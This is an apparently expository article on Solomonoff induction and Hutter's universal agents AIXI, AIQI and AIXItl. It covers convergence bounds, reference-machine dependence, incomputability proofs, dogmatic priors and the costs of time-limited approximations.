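Every program is deterministic, but M also covers random processes because a program can read random bits from the rest of its tape. For example, a 10-bit program might copy the rest of the tape to the output. The probability that a random tape starts with this program and makes it print a particular n-bit string is 2^−10 × 2^−n, which is 2^−10 times the string's probability under fair coin flips. Longer programs can turn the fair flips into biased ones or use them to simulate weather.

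M therefore has a second form, as a weighted average of probability distributions:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^−K(ν) × ν(x) over all distributions ν,

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The sum covers every distribution, semimeasures included, that an algorithm can approximate from below. M and ξ are not identical, but their ratio always stays between two fixed positive constants.

### Dominance and the convergence bound

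Suppose a computable distribution μ generates the data. The agent doesn't know μ, but μ is one of the distributions in the average. All the terms in the sum are non-negative, so dropping every term except the one for μ gives

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x).

This property is called dominance, and it holds for every string x. Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about forecasting:

log₂ 1/ξ(x) ≤ log₂ 1/μ(x) + K(μ).

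The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so its negative logarithm is a forecaster's total loss under the logarithmic score. The universal prior ξ loses at most K(μ) bits more than a forecaster that used the true distribution μ from the start, however long the data.

To turn this into a limit on errors, suppose that at some step the true probability of a 0 is p and the forecast is q. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that the forecaster's expected extra loss at that step is at least (2/ln 2) × (p − q)² bits. For a fair coin and a forecast of 0.6, the extra loss is 0.0294 bits and the inequality guarantees at least 0.0289. Since the expected extra losses at all steps add up to at most K(μ),

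the sum over all steps of E[(p − q)²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ),

where E is the average over data generated by μ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, credits the result to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff. If μ has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347, even if the data go on forever.

The bound holds exactly for binary data and the weighted average ξ. For M it holds up to an added constant, because M and ξ can differ by a constant factor. The errors are differences between the forecast and the true probability, not the outcome. A perfect forecaster of a fair coin therefore has zero error, even though it is as uncertain about the ten-thousandth toss as about the first.

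Because the sum is finite, the errors must tend towards zero, but a limit of 347 still allows the forecast to be off by more than 0.1 about 35,000 times on average, and it doesn't determine when those errors occur. The limit is tighter if the data follow a fixed sequence that a 1,000-bit program prints. M then gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^−1,000. This probability is the product of the probabilities M gives to each correct next bit, so it at least halves whenever one of them is 1/2 or less. That can happen at most 1,000 times.

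Running time does not appear anywhere in the bound. Take the pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed, and suppose the code of the generator is 2,000 bits long. Code and seed together make a program of about 2,128 bits, so M loses at most about 2,128 bits over the entire output, while a forecaster that cannot search the seeds loses about 1 bit at every step. M would give the same guarantee if each output bit took a billion years to compute. (Speed priors, by contrast, also lower a program's weight for its running time.)

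M also handles some cases that simpler priors handle badly. After seeing a hundred black ravens, the agent that spread its prior evenly over the proportion of black ones is nearly certain that the next will be black. But it gives only 101/1,101, or about 9%, to the next thousand all being black, and its credence that all ravens are black stays at zero however many black ravens it sees. M gives "always black" a positive weight from the start, because a short program prints an endless row of ones, and that weight approaches 1 as the black ravens accumulate.

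M's predictions can still be odd at particular moments. After n ones in a row, its probability for a 0 is roughly 2^−K(n), which is higher when n has a short description. M gives a 0 more probability after exactly 2^20 ones than after a typical number of similar size, because "print 2^20 ones and then a zero" is a short program. Hutter defends this in part by pointing to the software faults that people expected on 1 January 2000. The total bound limits how often such spikes can be large.

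Sterkenburg doubts that M's success has much to do with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. The proof needs only dominance, which any assignment of positive weights to all the distributions provides. However, the weights affect how fast the agent learns. They cannot add up to more than 1, so nearly all of the infinitely many distributions must have tiny weights. In M, the choice of reference machine determines which distributions get larger ones.

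### Dependence on the reference machine

Suppose a c-bit program lets machine U run any program written for machine V, as a compiler translates between programming languages. An L-bit program for V then becomes an (L + c)-bit program for U, so a string's complexity is at most c bits higher on U than on V, and U's prior for it is at least 2^−c times V's. This is called the invariance theorem. If V needs a d-bit translator to run U's programs, the two machines' odds between any two strings differ by a factor of at most 2^(c+d).

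Such a shift is easy to produce. If the shortest program for a sequence z on U has 1,000 bits, we can build a machine V that prints z when the first bit of a program is 0, and runs the rest of the program as U would when it is 1. The shortest program for z is then 1 bit long instead of 1,000, and every other program is one bit longer, so the odds in favour of z rise by a factor of 2^1,000. The translator from V to U accounts for nearly all of this shift, because it has to contain z and is therefore about 1,000 bits long, while the translator from U to V is a single bit.

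Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. In the example, they are right if z is false, because the first bit that departs from z eliminates the special program. V made all other programs longer by the same amount, so its predictions from then on are exactly those of U. In general, changing to a machine that makes the true distribution c bits more complex raises the bound on total squared error by a finite amount, about 0.35c.

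They also suggest putting everything the agent already knows in front of the new data. A string containing all of science would already be very long, so the predictions should depend little on the choice of machine.

How reassuring this is depends on the size of c. In his 2007 paper, Hutter considers 100 a reasonable size for such constants, and "maybe even" 2^30. A translator of 2^30 bits takes up 134 megabytes. If an agent makes one yes-or-no observation a second and loses 1 bit each time because of its choice of machine, it could keep losing bits for 34 years before reaching that limit, but many practical questions have to be settled with a few hundred observations.

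Some evidence also separates hypotheses very slowly. A toss of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time provides on average only 0.0003 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If the choice of machine has shifted the odds towards "fair" by a factor of 2^100, undoing the shift takes about 350,000 tosses. Data that two hypotheses predict equally well doesn't change the odds between them at all. For example, nothing observed in the first million steps can separate "always 1" from "1 for the first million steps, then 0". Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some reference machine predicts that continuation. Background knowledge helps only if it fits one of the rival hypotheses better than the other.

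Sterkenburg points out that how closely two machines agree depends on whether one fixes the machines or the sequence first. If the machines are fixed first, the complexities per bit that they assign to a sequence converge as it grows. But for a sequence that is already fixed, one can choose two machines so that the ratio between the probabilities they assign to it takes any value. A forecaster always predicts from a finite record, so the convergence doesn't remove the arbitrariness of today's forecast.

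One remedy would be to find a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter review an attempt by Markus Müller in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). He imagined moving at random between universal machines, with shorter translators making a move more likely, and looked for a distribution over machines that such moves would leave unchanged, but none exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

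For M, choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing a prior. Sterkenburg and others have proved that varying the machine yields exactly the same priors as varying the weights in the average ξ, provided the weights are computable. Solomonoff's theory narrows the problem of the priors by ruling out any prior that gives a computable pattern no weight, but it leaves the relative weights open. The choice matters more for agents that act as well as predict. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

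### The diagonal argument

M's guarantee covers every computable sequence, and no computable predictor can match it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a short proof. Let p be any program that reads the bits so far and always returns a prediction of 0 or 1. Another program can use p to print a sequence:

1. Run p on the empty string and print the opposite of its prediction.
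2. Run p on all the bits printed so far and print the opposite of its prediction.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The sequence is computable, because these three steps compute it, and p is wrong about every bit.

Suppose p predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It starts with a tie and predicts 0, so the first bit of the sequence that defeats it is 1. Now 1 is more common, so p predicts 1 and the second bit is 0. This produces another tie, and the pattern repeats. The full sequence is 101010…, which is easy to continue.

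Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions doesn't help. The program then prints whichever bit p considers less likely. This bit has a probability of at most 1/2, so p loses at least 1 bit at every step, as much as someone who always answers 1/2. (If the two probabilities are too close for the program to tell which is smaller, either bit will do, and p loses very nearly 1 bit.)

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a formal logic of induction. Putnam wanted an inductive method to be computable and to detect every computable pattern eventually. The argument shows that no method can meet both requirements.

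M is therefore not computable. If an algorithm could compute M's predictions, the three steps would yield a computable sequence on which M lost about 1 bit at every step, so its total loss would grow without limit. But M's loss on a computable sequence can't exceed the length of the shortest program that prints it. The three steps still define a sequence on which M's loss grows without limit, but no program prints that sequence, so this bound does not apply.

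Legg further concluded that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, because the program that defeats p consists of p and a few extra instructions. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long, even with unlimited computing time. This means that any computable predictor nearly as general as M must be far more complex than M's one-line definition.

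### How close an algorithm can get to M

No algorithm can compute M, but some can approach it. One such algorithm runs all programs in parallel, giving each more and more steps, and adds a program's weight to a running total as soon as its output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x) and never exceeds it, but the algorithm never shows how much weight is still missing. Functions that an algorithm can approach from below in this way are called lower semicomputable.

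The predictions are harder to compute because they are ratios of two such totals. Take the four programs from the example and suppose that B produces its first five bits before the others have printed anything. The estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is then 100%. It falls to 2/10 when A catches up, rises to 3/11 when C does, and falls to 3/13 when D has printed 0101. The estimates eventually settle, but they move in both directions before then, and there is no way to tell when they have settled. M's predictions are therefore only limit computable.

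| Quantity | What an algorithm can produce |
|---|---|
| Probability of a string under fair coin flips | The exact value |
| K(x) | Upper limits that fall to the true value |
| M(x) | Lower limits that rise to the true value |
| M's probability for the next bit | Estimates that converge but may move either way |

No algorithm can find rising lower limits for the predictions either. Sterkenburg proves this with a variation on the diagonal argument. If such an algorithm existed, a program could print ones while using it to look for a point at which M gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2. The program would always find such a point, because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable and M learns it. It would then print a 0 instead and start again with ones. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would lose more than 1 bit at each of infinitely many zeros, which its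 guarantee rules out.

Sterkenburg objects that limit computability is not enough for practical prediction, because a forecaster has to stop the calculation at some point and announce a number. If an algorithm decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and it fails on some computable sequence.

### Predictors with a time limit

The diagonal argument also applies to predictors with limited computation. Suppose a predictor p takes at most T steps for each prediction. A program that runs p and outputs the opposite bit makes p wrong every time, and it needs only slightly more than T steps per bit. Legg notes that the same reasoning works for limits on memory or any other resource, as long as reversing a bit uses little of that resource.

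Generating this sequence takes slightly more than the budget of T steps. The extra steps do not matter for broader budgets such as polynomial time. If p runs in polynomial time, so does the program that defeats it, even if that program must first recompute all the earlier bits. So no polynomial-time predictor is universal in the sense of learning every sequence that a polynomial-time program can generate.

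A secure pseudorandom generator, if one exists, defeats every polynomial-time predictor at once. The diagonal argument needs no unproved assumption, but it constructs a sequence that defeats only one given predictor, p. A predictor with slightly more computing time can forecast that sequence perfectly by running p and reversing its answers, although the same argument then gives a new sequence that defeats this second predictor.

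A predictor can be universal for sequences generated within a computing budget much smaller than its own. Legg describes one that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It then predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data and includes a next bit. Eventually it learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can print within 2^n steps. At a billion steps a second, a prediction from 20 bits of data needs about 4 trillion steps and takes a little over an hour, while one from 30 bits takes about 146 years. A generator needs only a few more steps than a predictor to defeat it, but this method needs roughly the square of a given budget to cover all generators with that budget.

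How much this matters depends on where the data come from. An opponent in a guessing game might do the opposite of what a forecaster's program predicts, if he had a copy of the program and a slightly faster computer. There is no reason to think that the weather depends on the program's predictions in this way.

Even without an opponent, a limited predictor must miss some computable patterns, and the choice of reference machine affects which ones. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this undermines the usual defence of Solomonoff's theory. Supporters reply to the complaint about the reference machine that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and to the complaint about incomputability that one can use computable approximations. These replies conflict because computable approximations do not always converge with one another. For example, two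 agents might use different machines and each try only programs of up to 20 bits. If the shortest program for the true sequence is 15 bits on the first machine and 40 bits on the second, the first agent can learn the sequence, but the second will never try the right program, however much data it sees.

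## AIXI: an ideal agent and the limits of its optimality

Solomonoff's theory covers predicting a sequence that the predictor cannot influence. Hutter's AIXI applies the same kind of prior to an agent whose actions affect its rewards and what it observes next.

### The AIXI equation

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ between 0 and 1. The agent wants as much total reward as possible up to a final cycle m, the horizon. With the notation slightly simplified, AIXI's next action in Hutter's theory is the aₖ that attains the maximum in

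max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where max(aₖ) means the best choice of aₖ, Σ(eₖ) means the sum over all possible percepts, and

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the sum of 2^−|q| over all programs q that output e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

Each program q is a candidate environment that reads actions and prints percepts on the reference machine. Its weight depends on its length, as in Solomonoff's prior. Any program that would have printed different percepts up to cycle k − 1 contributes nothing. Dividing the remaining weights by the probability of the history would turn them into posterior credences, but it would scale the totals for all actions equally, so the agent would choose the same action.

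The bracket holds the reward still to come along one possible future. The agent evaluates these futures backwards from cycle m. It averages over percepts, which it cannot control, and takes the maximum over its own actions. The operator max(aₖ₊₁) stands to the right of Σ(eₖ) because the agent will have seen eₖ by the time it chooses aₖ₊₁, and can adapt to it.

Suppose two cycles remain and only two programs, one for environment A and one for environment B, fit the history. The left button gives a reward of 0.4 in both environments. The right button gives 0 in A and 1 in B. A's program is 3 bits long and B's is 4 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, and the agent's credences are 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B.

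| Plan | Total in A | Total in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left twice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Each button once, in a fixed order | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| Right twice | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Right, then whichever button pays more | 0.4 | 2 | 0.93 |

AIXI presses the right button. If the reward is 0, this eliminates B, and AIXI switches to the left button for a reward of 0.4. If the reward is 1, this eliminates A, and AIXI presses the right button again. With only one cycle left, it would have pressed the left button, because the reward of 0.4 is higher than the right button's average of 0.33. AIXI explores when what it might learn is worth enough over the remaining cycles, and its equation contains no separate rule for exploring.

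The horizon therefore affects behaviour, and someone has to choose it. Later versions often replace it with discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with time, so that the total reward over an endless future is finite.

### What AIXI maximises

By definition, AIXI has the highest expected reward of any policy when ξ supplies the probabilities, but another policy may earn more in the actual environment. In the example, if A is the true environment, AIXI earns 0.4, while an agent that pressed the left button twice would earn 0.8.

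Hutter showed with two examples that agents cannot be guaranteed to keep such losses small in the long run. Prediction does have this guarantee, because the complexity of the true distribution limits the universal prior's total extra loss. In the first example, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with reward 1 forever, or to "hell", with reward 0 forever. Action 0 leads to heaven in one environment and action 1 does in the other, so any first action leads to hell in one of them.

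The second example has no traps. One of N possible actions always gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. If N is 2^20, identifying the right action takes about 20 bits, and a predictor missing 20 bits of information would incur a loss of about 20 bits. But an agent that tries an action learns only whether that action was right, so it may fail 1,048,575 times before it finds the right one. The number of errors can therefore grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment.

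Hutter thought it unfair to blame an agent heavily for one wrong decision that it had too little information to avoid. He argued that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" and looked for weaker senses in which he could prove it optimal. One was Pareto optimality, which a policy has if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is, even one that never does anything, when the environments include all the computable ones. To see why, take a policy π and a rival that chooses a different action after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it cannot do at least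 as well as π in every environment.

Another measure, Legg–Hutter intelligence, is a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score, but only if the test and the agent use the same prior.

### Dogmatic priors

In the button example, suppose B's program has 6 bits instead of 4. The agent's credence in B drops to 1/9, the exploratory plan averages only 0.58, and AIXI presses the left button twice. That button pays 0.4 in both environments, so the agent doesn't learn which one it is in. A longer horizon helps here, because the right button is worth trying when six or more cycles are left. Leike and Hutter constructed priors for which a longer horizon doesn't help.

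Let π be any computable policy and ε a small number, say 0.01. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever once the agent does anything else. Then build a new prior,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This prior is still universal, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no observation changes the odds between them, which stay at 1 to ε, or 100 to 1. Now scale total future reward to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent deviates, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so deviating is worth at most

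ε/(1 + ε) = 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099.

If AIXI expects more than 0.01 from following π, it follows π. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because fear of hell makes the agent stick to π, however arbitrary π is.

For example, π might be a policy for predicting bits that gets only every third one right, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior settles for an average of 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. (If it cared only about the next reward, the threat would have no force, and it would predict well.)

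A Solomonoff predictor that favours a false sequence recovers at the first wrong bit. AIXI may never see the evidence that would refute ν, because it would have to deviate from its policy to get that evidence. Its forecasts of the rewards from its own policy still converge to the truth, but it never finds out what other policies would have earned.

AIXI is still optimal under its own prior, and obeying π would be sensible if ξ′ fairly summarized the agent's information. But the theorem rules out the claim that AIXI is best whatever universal prior it starts with. On the Legg–Hutter measure, an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of reference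 machine.

### Restricting the prior or forcing exploration

One could object that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. However, their own figures suggest that accepting only machines with short translators to and from a standard one would not exclude every such prior. The dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The translator in the other direction mainly has to contain descriptions of the standard machine and of π. It is long if π is complicated, so the restriction would exclude those priors, but it need not be long if π is as simple as "do nothing".

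One can also restrict the environments to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, and the agent can always get back to any state. No mistake is permanent, so an agent that maximises expected reward under its prior eventually approaches the best possible value, provided it looks further and further ahead. This assumption rules out hell and all ordinary accidents that cannot be undone.

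A third option is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its credences, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that this agent's expected shortfall also tends to zero. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, roughly one draw in a hundred comes from ξ instead of ν. Sooner or later such a draw leads the agent to deviate, and the first reward above 0 after that eliminates ν.

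Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a stronger guarantee for an agent that has no model of its environment. Their agent, AIQI, uses universal induction to predict the return of each available action, which is its discounted reward over the next H cycles. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability it picks an action at random. The true return becomes known only H cycles later, so AIQI adds returns to its record at intervals of at least H cycles. With a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI comes within 0.1 of the best value if it predicts returns over 66 cycles, rounds them down to the nearest thousandth, and chooses at random once in a thousand cycles.

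Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays within the chosen margin at all times, not just on average. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can achieve this for margins below 1/4. The proof assumes that AIQI's candidate predictors include the true probabilities of its own returns. This is hard to satisfy because those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. The known way to satisfy it uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, so AIQI is still an ideal agent. AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from a record of another agent's actions. If another agent has chosen the actions so far, AIXI learns to act optimally from that record whenever any policy can. AIQI may not, because it learns what an action is worth when the other agent makes all the later choices.

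Exploration removes the prior's influence in the long run, but it doesn't make an agent safe. These optimality guarantees compare an agent's performance with the best it could achieve from its current situation, so an agent that has already fallen into hell counts as optimal. BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, will very probably be disastrous. With two buttons and the settings above, AIQI presses each button with a probability of at least 0.0005 per cycle. If one button is fatal, AIQI has a better than 99% chance of pressing it within 10,000 cycles. A prior that made the button's danger seem very likely would have protected AIXI, but the agent can't tell whether such a prior is accurate or dogmatic without pressing the button.

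### Why no program can be AIXI

AIXI inherits the incomputability of Solomonoff's prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this for every reference machine with a variation on the diagonal argument. Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. Then there would be a computable environment μ that runs this program alongside the agent. It pays 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever once the agent does anything else. Let w be the weight of μ in AIXI's prior. The contradiction takes three steps:

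1. AIXI acts in μ and earns nothing. Its forecasts of its own reward converge to the truth, so the value it expects eventually falls below w.
2. μ has correctly predicted every percept with certainty, so its posterior weight is still at least w. Deviating would earn 1 forever in μ, so deviating is worth at least w.
3. Deviating is therefore better than what AIXI does, although AIXI always takes the best action by its own prior.

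The assumption must be false, so no program computes AIXI. This argument uses an environment that rewards deviation and works for any universal prior, unlike the dogmatic prior argument, which needed a specially built prior that punished deviation.

AIXI is incomputable because it averages over all programs, not because it looks many cycles ahead. Looking ahead takes exponential time, but an algorithm can still find a policy within any chosen margin of the best if the agent knows the true environment and that environment is computable and certain to continue.

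Solomonoff's predictions are at least limit computable, and Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be too, since otherwise it could not guide practical work. AIXI, as Hutter first defined it for an infinite future, fails to be limit computable for two reasons. The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value. An algorithm can keep improving its estimates of both values, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so the algorithm never settles on an action. Accepting any action whose value is within a margin ε of the best solves this problem.

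The other reason is that some programs stop printing percepts, and Hutter's definition counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues with no further reward. Under this definition, the first action has a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second. Determining which futures last forever is harder than determining whether a program halts. On some reference machines, even a near-optimal version of this agent is not limit computable.

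Leike and Hutter's remedy is to count every reward the agent receives, whether or not the environment later ends.

| Agent | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|
| Near-optimal, in a known computable environment that never ends | Compute its actions |
| AIXI, exactly optimal | Not compute its actions, on any reference machine |
| Near-optimal AIXI, counting only endless futures | Not even approach its actions in the limit, on some reference machines |
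| Near-optimal AIXI, counting all rewards received | Approach its actions in the limit, on every reference machine |

The margin in the last row can shrink towards zero over time, so the agent loses very little. But Sterkenburg's objection to limit computable predictions also applies to actions, because an agent must stop calculating at some point in order to act.

### Goals other than reward

How we treat environments that end matters more when the agent maximizes something other than reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace total reward with a utility function, which assigns a value to a whole history. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning roughly that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its value. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example,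 if an agent's only reward is 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button in cycle t, it should press eventually, but waiting one more cycle always earns a higher reward.

Defining a utility function also requires deciding how to treat the missing probability of a semimeasure. It can be read as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this reading and propose another, in which the hypotheses have merely stopped making predictions and the agent does not know what follows. They then value each policy under the worst way of assigning the missing probability.

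Whether an end to the percepts is read as death or as ignorance can change which action is best. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter describe, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. A reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^−t, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an end to the percepts means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, and 1 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation still gives 1 per cycle, and always taking action 2 is worth 4/3.

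When 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives zero reward, so both readings give the value that Leike and Hutter use. In this case, and for many other utility functions on the ignorance reading, an algorithm can approach the value of the best policy from below. This property is stronger than limit computability, but it does not directly improve the result for near-optimal AIXI. Dogmatic priors also remain possible, because the theory allows discounted reward as a utility function.

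## AIXItl: what a limit on time and program length changes

No program can compute AIXI, so a usable agent has to be a substitute that finishes each decision within a known number of steps. Ideally, it would take at most t steps per cycle and do at least as well as every other agent with that limit. Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, just as no distribution computable within a time limit dominates all the others computable within it. He therefore allows the agent some constant multiple of t steps. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives two such constructions. One limits the programs that model the environment, and the other, AIXItl, limits the policies the agent can choose from.

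### Limiting the environment models

AIXI averages over environment programs of every length, including some that run forever without producing the next percept. The obvious repair is to keep only the short, fast ones. Let ρ be a model of the environment, meaning a program that computes the probability of any sequence of percepts given the agent's actions. Hutter's time-limited mixture is

ξₜₗ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = the sum of 2^−|ρ| × ρ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) over all models ρ of at most l bits that finish within t steps.

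The sum is finite, so a computer can evaluate it exactly. If the true environment is one of these models, ξₜₗ dominates it, just as Solomonoff's prior dominates every computable distribution. Hutter thinks many problems meet this condition, such as minimizing a function that is easy to compute. A game against a strong opponent may not meet it, because the model would have to include the opponent's thinking.

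To choose an action, the agent puts ξₜₗ in place of ξ in the AIXI equation and works through every possible future. With Y possible actions, X possible percepts and h cycles to look ahead, there are (X × Y)^h futures, so a decision takes on the order of

(X × Y)^h × 2^l × t steps.

If each side in a chess game has about 30 legal moves, one cycle (a move and the opponent's reply) has 900 possible outcomes. Three cycles have 729 million, and ten have about 3.5 × 10^29.

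An agent given the true model would need (X × Y)^h × t steps to check every future. The mixture takes 2^l times as long but doesn't need to be given the model. Hutter nevertheless considers it practically useless for chess. A program that checks every continuation can look only a few moves ahead in a reasonable time, and it plays very badly. Even without the factor 2^l, the mixture would be guaranteed only to match that program. Strong chess programs skip most continuations and evaluate unfinished positions by approximate rules. These shortcuts are part of the player's policy, so a search through models of the environment will not find them. Hutter also objects that the mixture starts from scratch in every cycle, whereas practical systems reuse their earlier work.

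Prediction largely avoids the problem. Predicting a bit requires looking only one step ahead, and two possible predictions and two possible outcomes give only four futures to check. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) therefore calls time-limited priors suitable for predicting sequences but not for AIXI.

In the agent that Hutter named AIXItl, l and t limit the policies, and the environment programs can still have any length and running time. People often describe AIXItl instead as AIXI with its hypotheses restricted to short, fast programs, as does *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019). That description fits the time-limited mixture.

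### Policies that rate themselves

A policy can be any program that reads the history and gives the next action, so a chess program with all its shortcuts counts as one. Hutter's idea is to run every policy of at most l bits for up to t steps and take the action of the best one. For this, the agent needs a way to tell which policy is best. The ideal measure is the reward that a policy p can expect under AIXI's prior:

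The value V(p) of a program p is a weighted sum over all environment programs q that fit the history. Each q contributes the reward p would collect in it from now until the last cycle, multiplied by 2^−|q|, where |q| is the length of q.

No algorithm can compute V exactly, because none can identify all the programs that fit. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) roughly summarises AIXItl as searching, within the two limits, for the shortest program that maximises expected reward. The summary is correct that AIXItl searches over programs that choose actions, but it leaves out how the agent could know the expected reward.

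Hutter has each policy output a number w along with its action, as an estimate of its own V. Since a policy could output any number, he admits only those for which there is a proof that w never exceeds V, in any cycle and after any history. He calls these policies valid approximations.

Such policies are easy to construct because Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative. A policy can run environment programs for as long as its time allows. Whenever one reproduces the history, the policy adds to its total the program's weight times the reward the program would give. Stopping early leaves out only terms that are zero or positive, so the total cannot exceed V. One proof about the policy's code therefore covers every history. With enough time, policies of this kind come arbitrarily close to the best value any policy can have.

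AIXItl has a third limit, l_P, on the length of proofs. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it encodes a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some policy never overrates itself. Keep the policies that have such a proof.
2. Discard every policy longer than l bits.
3. Give each remaining policy t steps per cycle. If it has not answered by then, stop it, count its claim as 0 and assign it an arbitrary action.
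4. In each cycle, show all the policies the actual history and collect their actions and claims.
5. Take the action of the policy with the highest claim, receive the next percept and return to step 4.

The first three steps happen only once. Policies can keep information from one cycle to the next, which deals with Hutter's objection to starting from scratch.

The two buttons from the discussion of AIXI can serve as an example, again with two cycles left and weights of 1/8 for environment program A and 1/16 for B. The left button gives a reward of 0.4 in both environments, and the right button gives 0 in A and 1 in B. Suppose A runs quickly, B needs a trillion steps to produce a percept, and the first two policies below calculate their claims by running environment programs.

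| Policy | V | Claim if t is a billion | Claim if t is ten trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left twice | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| Right, then whichever button pays more | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.175 |
| Right twice, always claiming 2 | 0.125 | excluded | excluded |

AIXItl never runs the third policy, because that policy overestimates its own value and a sound formal system can't prove otherwise. With a billion steps, the other two policies have time to evaluate only A. "Left twice" earns 0.8 there, so its claimed value is 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.100, while the exploring policy earns 0.4, for a claimed value of 0.050. AIXItl therefore presses the left button. With ten trillion steps and the same prior and history, both policies can also include B, and AIXItl presses the right button, as AIXI would.

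(V is smaller here than the averages of 0.80 and 0.93 given for AIXI because Hutter does not divide by the total weight of the programs that fit, 3/16. An algorithm can approach that total only from below, so a policy that divided by its estimate could overrate itself.)

### The theorem and its costs

Suppose a policy p has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most l_P bits that its claimed value never exceeds its true value. Hutter proves that in every cycle, after every history, AIXItl acts on a claimed value at least as high as p's. He calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p. The theorem holds because p is one of the policies AIXItl runs, and AIXItl picks the one with the highest claimed value.

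The program for AIXItl is short because it consists of a fixed search procedure and the three numbers l, t and l_P, and even a billion takes only 30 bits to write down. If l is large, the program easily fits within AIXItl's own length limit, but it cannot run within the time limit.

The setup takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, because there are 2^(l_P) strings and checking each one takes about l_P² steps. After that, each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. The table gives examples for a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, ignoring constant factors.

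| Task | Limits | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | l = 100, t = 10^9 | about 10^39 | 4 × 10^13 years |
| One cycle | l = 8,192, t = 10^9 | about 10^2,475 | 3 × 10^2,449 years |
| Setup | l_P = 1,000 | about 10^307 | 3 × 10^281 years |

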